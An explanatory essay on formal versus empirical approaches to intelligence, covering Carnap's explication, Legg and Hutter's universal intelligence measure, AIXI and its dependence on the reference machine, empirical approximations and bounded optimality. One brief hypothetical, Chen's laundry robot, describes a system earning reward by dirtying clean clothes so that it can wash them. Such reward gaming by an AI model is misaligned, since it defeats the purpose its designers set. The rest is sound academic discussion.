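# Is intelligence best studied as a formal mathematical object or as a natural phenomenon?

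## What separates the two ways of studying intelligence?

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what kind of subject intelligence is. The formal view is that the best way to study it is to define it mathematically and prove what follows from the definition. The empirical view is that intelligence already exists in people, animals and machines, and that the best way to study it is to look for its regularities and causes through observation, measurement and experiment.

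The difference is between questions that can be answered by reasoning from a definition and questions that require investigating the world. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself. Since 7 × 13 = 91, 91 is not prime, and no measurement could change that. The cause of lightning is a question of the second kind. People had a word for lightning for thousands of years, but they had to investigate storms, not just think about the word, to learn that lightning is an electrical discharge.

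"Is this system intelligent?" resembles both kinds of question. Answering it requires some idea of what counts as intelligent, so it looks like the question about 91. But people recognised intelligence in children and crows long before anyone had defined it, and they seemed to be pointing at something real, as they were with lightning. Computer programs make the comparison harder still, because a program is a mathematical object that follows fixed rules, yet its makers often have to run it to find out what it will do.

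### Basic terms

An agent is a system that acts, such as a rat in a maze or a program that plays chess. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on, such as the rat's maze. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A reward is a signal, usually a number, that indicates how well the agent is doing.

Rewards matter in testing rats because a tester cannot explain the task to them. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based their definition of machine intelligence on rewards because a machine may not understand instructions either. They acknowledge that, with this approach, a tester cannot easily tell whether an agent that scores badly failed to solve the task or failed to work out what the task was.

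A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, built from layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors or earns more reward. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that have had further training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

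### Theorems, laws and definitions

A theorem is a statement proved from axioms and definitions. An empirical law is a general statement that fits measurements. Hooke's law, for example, is that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but this holds only up to a certain weight. A theorem cannot break down in that way, but it covers only things that meet its assumptions, and finding out which things do requires observation. A theorem about agents with unlimited computing power may be beyond doubt and describe nothing that anyone will ever build, while a law fitted to small neural networks describes real objects but may fail for larger ones.

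Definitions differ in a similar way. A stipulated definition sets what a word will mean. Mathematicians exclude 1 from the primes because it makes their theorems tidier, and it would be odd to call that a factual mistake. A discovered definition describes what something turned out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives John Locke's example of gold. People associate the name with the idea of a yellow, heavy, malleable body that melts. Locke called this idea the nominal essence and distinguished it from the real essence, the inner constitution on which those properties depend. Chemists later identified that constitution when they found that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, a finding that could have been wrong.

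Intelligence can have a discovered definition of this sort only if there is something to discover. Philosophers would ask whether intelligence is a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains as a grouping that does not depend on humans. Seymour Papert, a pioneer of AI at MIT, doubted that any single mechanism would explain all of intelligence. In the opening essay of Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he argued that even if all thinking shared one mechanism, it might explain very little, much as an account of how life began would not reveal what a tiger looks like.

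Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a related split between realists and pluralists. Realists believe that intelligence is a single capacity measurable across all systems, while pluralists believe that it is many capacities, each tied to its own context. This split differs from the one between the formal and empirical views. For example, a psychologist who infers a single general ability from thousands of test scores is a realist, but did not start from a definition of intelligence.

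### Carnap's explication

There is a middle course between laying down a meaning at will and discovering one. Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, called it explication, and gave his fullest account of it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). To explicate a concept is to replace a vague everyday version with a more exact one that does its work better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he judged the replacement by four criteria:

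- Similarity: the new concept should cover many of the intended uses of the old one, though not all of them.
- Exactness: it should belong to a clear and precise framework, often a mathematical one.
- Fruitfulness: it should be useful in theories, for instance in stating laws.
- Simplicity: where candidates do equally well on everything else, the simplest is best.

Similarity and fruitfulness can conflict, and Carnap was willing to give up a good deal of similarity. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists changed the concept of fish to exclude whales because they found that more useful. Carnap also noticed that scientific concepts often start as a yes-or-no matter ("warm"), turn into a comparison ("warmer than") and end as a number (a temperature of 25 degrees). He did not think that every concept had to become numerical, and he allowed that some psychological concepts might have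 no adequate numerical version. A comparison can be good enough. Brun (2016), who describes explication as re-engineering a concept for the sake of theory, gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them scratches which.

Carnap's work on "confirmation" shows what the method can do. He distinguished two things that scientists might mean when they say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. H is absolutely confirmed when its probability given the evidence, P(H | E), is above some threshold. It is incrementally confirmed when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), its probability before the evidence. If a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, the result confirms the disease incrementally, but the patient still probably doesn't have it. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that several plausible assumptions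 about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap answered that some of these assumptions are about absolute confirmation and others are about incremental confirmation, so they should not be combined.

"Intelligence" may cover a similar mixture. Legg and Hutter begin by asking whether its core is learning quickly, knowing a lot, using language, reasoning abstractly or being creative, and a system could do well on one of these and badly on another. Their method is close to explication. To keep their formal measure similar to the informal concept, they collected experts' definitions and extracted the common features. They then put those features into an equation for universal intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. They also point out that if the number of an animal's offspring measured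 its intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Nobody would accept that measure, even though it is exact and very simple, because it is too far from what people mean by intelligence.

Fruitfulness is harder to judge, because the formula alone does not show it. It depends on whether other researchers can later use the new concept to explain, predict or build something. So even a purely mathematical definition, if its author offers it as an explication, must be judged partly by what others do with it after publication.

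The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace a vague concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". Someone who asks what intelligence is and gets a theorem about expected reward may agree. Carnap replied that the original problem was often a product of vague language, and that in such cases nothing of value is lost when it disappears. This reply works well for confirmation, but less well for questions about something people can already observe, since a clearer vocabulary would not have told anyone what causes lightning. Carnap's method also limits what the formal view can claim, because no explication of a concept is the correct one, only better or worse for a given purpose. Legg and Hutter write that their equation "formally captures the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense", which sounds like a larger claim than explication can support.

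### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the formal view often mix up three claims: that mathematics is useful for describing intelligence, that a definition can settle what intelligence is, and that experiments are unnecessary.

Almost everybody accepts that mathematics is useful for studying intelligence. Psychologists use statistics to summarise the correlations among test scores, and machine learning researchers fit formulas that relate a network's error to its size. Both groups work from data, and neither needs to define intelligence first. Kepler's laws of planetary motion are a much older example of mathematical laws derived from observations rather than from the meaning of "planet".

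One can also believe that a definition settles what intelligence is and still want experiments, just as someone who knows the definition of temperature still has to measure how hot a room is. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would ideally also be practical as a test, which suggests that they saw value in testing.

The clearest case against experiments comes from agent foundations, a field that seeks a mathematical theory of agents, mostly for the sake of AI safety. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant, and gives several reasons. The powerful agents that the theory is about did not yet exist, and building one to study would be too dangerous. Existing models did not show the behaviour in question. Researchers also already know the laws underlying AI systems, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms,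 but don't understand what follows from them. Altair compares the field with the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without, as far as Altair can tell, resolving any difficulty by experiment.

One reader replied to the essay that it takes experiments to connect mathematics to reality. Most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, the reader argued, and people remember the exceptions. Humans are available for study and current AI models are cheap to test, so a theory of agents that explains neither gives little reason to trust it about future machines. The reader added that computation may be unusual in having such a clean definition. Another reader objected that relativity, information theory and Turing's machines all owed a great deal to thinking from first principles, and that most experiments also produce nothing useful.

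These examples show that important concepts can come from reasoning without experiments, but not that the concepts need no checking afterwards, and physicists did check relativity. The comparison with computation is also weaker than it looks, because by Altair's own account researchers could stop consulting reality once they had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer. Agent foundations does not have such a definition yet, and Altair writes that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair sees no use for experiments, yet does not claim that any definition has settled the matter. The hope that the right objects exist is close to what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls realism about rationality, the belief that intelligence can have a formal theory, as momentum does.

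### Origins

Turing (1950) took up the question of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published the same year as Carnap's book. He argued that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people use the word, an opinion poll could answer "Can machines think?", which he considered absurd. So he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

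Turing thought the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he conceded that he could not drop it altogether, because people would disagree about whether his substitute was fair. He also granted that a machine might fail the game because it thought quite differently from a person. A pass would therefore be stronger evidence than a failure. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

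Turing's paper draws on both views. He used mathematics to narrow the problem to a single digital computer, which, with enough storage and speed and the right program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. But only a trial with real interrogators can show whether a given program plays the imitation game well.

The field got its name a few years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people to study "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This is a strong form of the claim that mathematics is useful, and it does not require a definition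 of intelligence as a whole. Their seven topics included both mathematical and experimental work. One was a theory of how to measure the efficiency of a calculation, which requires proofs. Another was networks of artificial neurons, which they noted others had already studied both theoretically and experimentally.

By the 1970s researchers had begun to divide themselves into "neats" and "scruffies". The psychologist Abelson (1981), in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, published the labels and credited them to an unnamed colleague, whom Grand Text Auto (2008) identifies as Roger Schank. Neats want order and predictability, while scruffies accept things as they come. Aaron Sloman, in a newsgroup thread preserved as Engelson, Hirst and colleagues' *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (1996), remembered Stanford as mostly neat, with its logic and general-purpose methods, and MIT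 as mostly scruffy, with programs full of knowledge about particular domains. A group at Carnegie Mellon under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs as models of human thinking. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, argues that researchers also used the labels to claim legitimacy for some approaches over others.

Abelson, who counted himself a scruffy, complained that elegant formalisms tend to work only in one small area. Anthropologists had found that a few components such as sex and generation describe kinship terms exactly. They hoped to analyse whole cultures in the same way, but found that almost nothing else in a language is so orderly. The theory of rational choice did worse as psychology, because experimental subjects kept violating it. He also admitted that his own side's work had flaws. His group at Yale wrote programs that understood stories using "scripts", stereotyped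 sequences of events such as a visit to a restaurant, and at least one of those programs would have accepted a script in which the customer eats the bill and hands the food to the cashier.

The distinction between neat and scruffy research only partly matches the one between the formal and empirical views. A hand-written restaurant script is scruffy but isn't an observation of anything, and a researcher can write a neat program in logic without defining intelligence. Neural networks fit the neat and scruffy labels worst. Sloman remarked in 1996 that their designers start from neat mathematics and end up with networks whose behaviour on hard problems is scruffy and difficult to understand.

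## What does a mathematical definition of intelligence say?

Legg and Hutter summarized the experts' definitions by saying that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this summary into their equation for universal intelligence, they had to decide how to score an agent in one environment, which environments to include, and how much each should count.

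### Scoring an agent in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count of past results can do better.

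If agents are ranked by their total reward, the ranking can depend on how long the test lasts. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per cycle. But at 5 per cent per cycle an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and every other fixed rate sets its own limit. To avoid an adjustable setting in their definition, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment determines how much its early and late rewards count.

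The value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected total reward of an agent that follows π in μ. It lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter wanted the widest possible range of environments, so they included every one that a computer could simulate and that stays within the limit on total reward. They left out incomputable environments because a computer couldn't run a test in one, and because most would have too little structure for an agent to learn. Their definition still allows random events such as coin tosses, because a computer can calculate the probabilities, and no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

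### Giving simple environments more weight

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Almost anyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data, so an examiner who marks 58 wrong is assuming that the simpler rule is better.

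They measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer, called the reference machine, print x. The reference machine must be universal, meaning it can run any other computer's programs if it first receives a suitable translator. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long string of coin-toss results almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

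An environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 4 bits has 1/16. The weight equals the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

A complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still assign such an environment a low weight, because they apply Occam's razor to hypotheses about how an environment works and not to the policies that succeed in it.

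*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing agents in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Weights with a finite sum must be tiny for all but a few environments, but this requirement does not determine which few should get the largest weights. A tester who cared about life on Earth could favor environments that resemble forests and offices, even if their programs were long.

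### The sum and its rankings

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the sum of its values in all these environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The definition works like the average reward of an agent placed in a random environment, where simpler environments are more likely. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that summing over environments assumes that performance in them can be compared on a single scale. The definition does not limit how much an agent can compute.

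Legg and Hutter checked the formula by reasoning about how several agents would score, without calculating any scores. An agent that acts at random cannot exploit even the simplest regularity, so they place it at the bottom of the scale, at least among agents that are not trying to fail. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. Its value in chess is very high, but chess is a single complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

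A simple table learner ranks above both of them. It records which rewards followed each action after each observation. It then picks the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random action the other 10 per cent. Nearly every environment has some structure that such an agent can use.

A learner whose table covers the last two cycles ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that gives a reward only when the agent changes its action, so the best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The learner with the longer memory can relate its current action to its previous one, which the simple table learner cannot do. An agent that also plans two rewards ahead does better again, for instance in a playground where climbing a slide brings no reward but sliding down brings more than resting at the bottom.

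Most people would probably rank these agents the same way. Humans are harder to place. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives each a probability proportional to its weight. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. To choose an action, it considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments according to their current probabilities. This method gets the highest score because Υ also averages expected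 reward over the environments, with the same starting weights.

Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to fit AIXI's equations, so AIXI's position at the top is not independent evidence for the measure. No one can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if a program could, there would be far too many possible futures to consider.

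### Why the reference machine matters

The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. For any two universal machines A and B, there is a translator program that makes B imitate A. Anyone who puts the translator in front of a program for A has a program for B that does the same thing. So nothing is more complex on B than on A by more than the length of the translator, and the same argument works with A and B exchanged. In the form given by *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), there is a constant c such that, for every string x:

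K_A(x) − c ≤ K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

The constant c hardly matters for very complex strings, since a hundred bits make little difference to a million. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so a change of up to c bits in K can multiply a weight by anything from 2^(−c) to 2^c. The environments with the shortest programs have the largest weights, and for them c may be larger than K itself.

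In an invented example with only three environments, a generalist earns 0.6 in each, while a specialist earns 1.0 at chess and 0.1 in the other two. Real environments would need much longer programs than these three.

| Environment | Generalist's value | Specialist's value | Complexity and weight on machine A | Complexity and weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
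| Maze | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 10 bits, 1/1,024 |
| Chess | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 bits, 1/1,024 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On machine A, the generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/32 + 1/1,024), or about 0.169. The specialist scores 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/1,024, or about 0.029. Machine B has the rules of chess almost built in, so a very short program can set up a game. On this machine the generalist scores about 0.319 and the specialist about 0.503, so the ranking reverses.

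The complexities in the table change by at most 9 bits, which the invariance theorem allows if c = 9. The ranking changes because the change of machine scales the weights by different factors. It multiplies the weight of Chess by 512, but divides that of Lever by 8 and that of Maze by 32.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

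### Leike and Hutter's results

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large, even for AIXI, without some restriction on the machine. They used the same measure, except with discounted rewards and a slightly wider class of environments.

Leike and Hutter's main device is a "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, an outcome they call "hell". A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and one can design a universal machine that gives it an enormous weight. An AIXI that uses this machine initially assigns a probability close to 1 that departing from the policy leads to hell.

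Suppose that hell has 100 times as much weight as everything else together. If AIXI disobeys, it can expect at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, or about 0.0099, so it will obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Obeying gives it no evidence that hell isn't real, because it would see the same things either way.

Systems that only make predictions do not have this problem. A program that predicts the next bit of a sequence sees the correct bit every time, whatever it predicted, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a task with a reward for every correctly predicted bit, in which a dogmatic AIXI that plans more than one step ahead could get only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. Yet Legg and Hutter had listed prediction among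 the problems in which AIXI was sure to become optimal.

Leike and Hutter prove several results about Υ, which hold for any margin ε above zero, however small:

- For any machine A there is a machine B such that B's version of AIXI, when scored on A, comes within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For any version of AIXI there is a machine on which it scores at most ε, although other policies score at least 1 − ε.
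- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it comes within ε of the highest possible score.

If only a fixed number of cycles count, there is a machine on which all policies tie for the highest score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also looked at a standard of success that needs no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. To compare a policy with a challenger, they find a point at which the two act differently and construct an environment that leads up to it. From then on, the environment gives the maximum reward forever if the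 agent acts as the original policy does, and no reward otherwise. Such an environment is always computable, so every challenger does worse than the original policy in at least one environment in the class.

Leike and Hutter argue that all remaining results about AIXI's optimality are either trivial or subjective, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. They add that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Hutter is a sympathetic critic, since he invented AIXI and helped to define universal intelligence.

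### Attempts to settle the choice

Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic machines unnatural, which would be a reason not to choose one, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one in 2010. Müller measured how easily universal machines can imitate one another by the length of the translators. He looked for a stable probability distribution over machines that would favour the natural ones, but no such distribution exists.

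One could also require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a trusted one, but someone would then have to choose the trusted machine. The requirement also might not exclude dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs a translator of at most 7 bits to imitate the trusted machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the dogmatic policy, but that description can be short if the policy is to do nothing.

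Averaging over all the machines does not avoid the choice either. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction, to action. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that any weighted average over the machines is equivalent to Solomonoff induction on some single universal machine. However, if the predictor adjusts the weights after each sequence it observes, its average excess error falls to zero as the data set grows. This result is about prediction, so it does not help an agent that never explores, and it relies on experience rather than the definition to select the machine.

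A more modest reply is to rely only on results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as normal practice in the mathematical theory of complexity and adopts it for its own theory. The practice works well for that theory, but it would leave universal intelligence with no rankings. Because every policy is Pareto optimal, if two policies ever earn different rewards, each does better than the other in some environment. A tester who prefers one can pick a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where that policy wins. For example, Deep Blue beats the table learner on any machine that gives chess enough weight.

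### Approximating the measure

Even with a machine chosen, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by generating random programs, running each one as an environment, and averaging the rewards that an agent earned. They didn't have to calculate K, because a random process produces a given n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs appear more often and the average needs no separate weights. They called the resulting score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

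For their reference machine, they used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and they ran each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested six agents. Over 100,000 cycles the ranking, from lowest to highest, was:

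1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0).
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. On shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score.

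The ranking also held under small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape or a different order of observation and reward. This is some evidence that ordinary machines cause fewer problems than the ones Leike and Hutter later constructed. But these were all variants of one language, and Legg and Veness call their result a single data point. They also accept that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. Almost 40 per cent of the environment programs had 10 symbols or fewer, the very shortest were not interesting, and by about 30 symbols many were incomprehensible to the researchers.

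Legg and Veness considered using a more complex machine that resembles the real world, so that each kind of problem would come up about as often as it does in life. They decided that such a machine would be too hard to build. Using one would also change the character of the definition, since somebody would have to study the world to find out what the machine should contain.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses language models as reference machines. A program that lists the monarchs of England on a bare universal computer has to contain their names, whereas a language model needs only the prompt "the kings and queens of England". Program length is then measured as the improbability of the prompt under the model, in bits. Hernández-Orallo also replaces Kolmogorov complexity, K, with a computable relative, Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to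 the length of the program. Each test item is a sequence to continue, and a sequence is included only if no rival rule of similar length gives a different answer.

Twelve language models took the test. Performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' ability scores correlated at 0.76 with an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. These figures are encouraging, though twelve models is a small sample. One drawback is that the scale now depends on human culture, whereas Legg and Hutter had presented universal intelligence as in no way centred on humans. They had also criticised the C-test, an earlier sequence test by Hernández-Orallo, because a system that only continues sequences never has to act or explore, and the new test has the same limitation.

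### Other recent proposals

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. Anyone can calculate the result. But somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, and Legg and Hutter had criticised another formal test for leaving the choice of problems open.

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence without using rewards, as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. A system that has seen pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, is "ε-intelligent" about that style if a chosen set of judges cannot tell its pictures from genuine ones beyond a tolerance ε. This definition suits image generators, which have no obvious environment or goal. It does not require learning, and it accepts memorised answers if they fit the concept. Ng also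 counts a species that reproduces as an expression of intelligence, which comes close to measuring intelligence by number of offspring, a measure on which bacteria might score highest.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines a system as having high "intelligence density" if it produces many independent outputs from a short description. A lookup table scores low because it needs a separate entry for every answer. The score depends on the domain, such as arithmetic or a board game. The paper's justification is that intelligence is always relative to some domain.

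*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions using Carnap's criteria for a good explication. Chen takes Legg and Hutter to define intelligence as a form of adaptation to the environment, and finds this too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect several species, yet few people would call them intelligent. Chen also argues that a focus on adaptation undervalues planning. Both objections are stronger against the word "adaptation" than against Legg and Hutter's equation. A tardigrade would earn little reward in most computable environments, and Legg and Hutter's playground example shows that planning raises an agent's score.

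Chen proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This would separate two abilities that Υ measures together. An agent that understands its environment but acts badly may earn no more reward than one that understands nothing, and Υ would then give both the same score.

### Is it a good explication?

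On similarity, the measure does well with simple agents. A table learner that can cope with many situations seems more intelligent than a machine that only plays chess, and most people would also agree that a longer memory helps. The measure does less well when an agent can earn rewards by acting foolishly. Chen imagines a laundry robot that succeeds in its environment by dirtying clean clothes, because it is rewarded for washing dirty ones.

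The equation is exact once someone chooses a reference machine, although nobody can calculate its value. Until then, it stands for a family of measures that give conflicting results, so even the comparison "more intelligent than", which could have been enough for Carnap, has no fixed meaning.

Whether a definition of intelligence is fruitful depends on what sort of concept intelligence is. Carnap, in a passage that Chen quotes, asks for theorems if a concept is logical and for empirical laws if it is not. Researchers have proved many theorems about universal intelligence, including the ones that revealed its limits. But if intelligence is a property of rats, people and language models, theorems are not enough, and a high score should also predict something else about the agent. Hernández-Orallo's correlations are a start, but they come from a related test that uses a different measure of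 complexity and a machine with a lot of human knowledge built in.

Simplicity is the measure's best point, since the whole definition fits on one line, but for Carnap it was only a tie-breaker.

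## Can the mathematics describe agents with limited computing power?

AIXI examines every possible future before each action, and its environment does not change while it does so. Real agents have limited time and memory, and the world keeps changing while they think. They are also part of that world. A robot in a kitchen cannot store a complete model of the kitchen, because the model would have to include the robot and everything in its memory. A leaking pipe could also destroy the circuits the robot thinks with. We may therefore learn little about any agent that could exist from a theory of an unlimited observer outside the world.

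Researchers who favour definitions and proofs have answered by trying to put these limits into the definitions.

### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian argued that AI had been pursuing a standard no machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good the results are. But working out which action that is takes time. A chess program that is sure to find the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could first calculate how much thought each decision deserves, but this calculation also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

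Limits on computing power can even change which behaviour is best, so a theory of unlimited agents is not always a good approximation to limited ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When two unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.) Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate.

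Their solution was to look for the best program instead of the best action, because programs are what designers control. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

M is the machine, and E is the environment, or a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in E, and "argmax" means the program with the highest V. Such a program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

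Suppose a machine can run two programs. Program A takes 10 seconds to give an answer worth 0.9, and program B takes 1 second to give one worth 0.7. Each second of delay reduces an answer's value by 0.03.

| Program | Original machine | Machine five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.60 | 0.9 − 0.03 × 2 = 0.84 |
| B | 0.7 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.67 | 0.7 − 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.694 |

B is the better program on the original machine, but A is better on the faster one, and on any machine more than 1.35 times as fast as the original. A would also be better on the original machine if the penalty for each second of delay were less than about 0.022. An engineer cannot choose between the programs from the formula alone, because somebody first has to time them, check the quality of their answers and find out how large the penalty for delay is.

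Unlike the reference machine in universal intelligence, M is the agent's own hardware, which an engineer can inspect. The environments and their probabilities are harder to establish, and Russell and Subramanian leave them for the designer to specify.

Russell and Subramanian also worked out a more realistic case, a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine must finish with each letter before the next arrives, and it cannot predict exactly when that will be. It can use several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. They proved that certain methods find the best sequence of networks to run, typically a quick one followed by slower ones, so that an answer is ready if the next letter comes early. In a simulation with about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The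 proof guarantees that the sequence is the best for the numbers supplied, which in this simulation came from an assumed formula for how accuracy rises with running time. A real sorting office would have to measure its own.

Because strict bounded optimality is so sensitive to details, Russell and Subramanian also proposed a looser version that ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. They showed how to build one program that meets this standard for many deadlines. It runs programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 time units, and so on, one after another. In their example, it needs a machine four times faster to match a program designed for the actual deadline.

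The looser standard gives more general theorems but less guidance on which program to choose. In the invented example, A would match B's 0.67 on a machine about 1.3 times faster, so both programs meet the standard.

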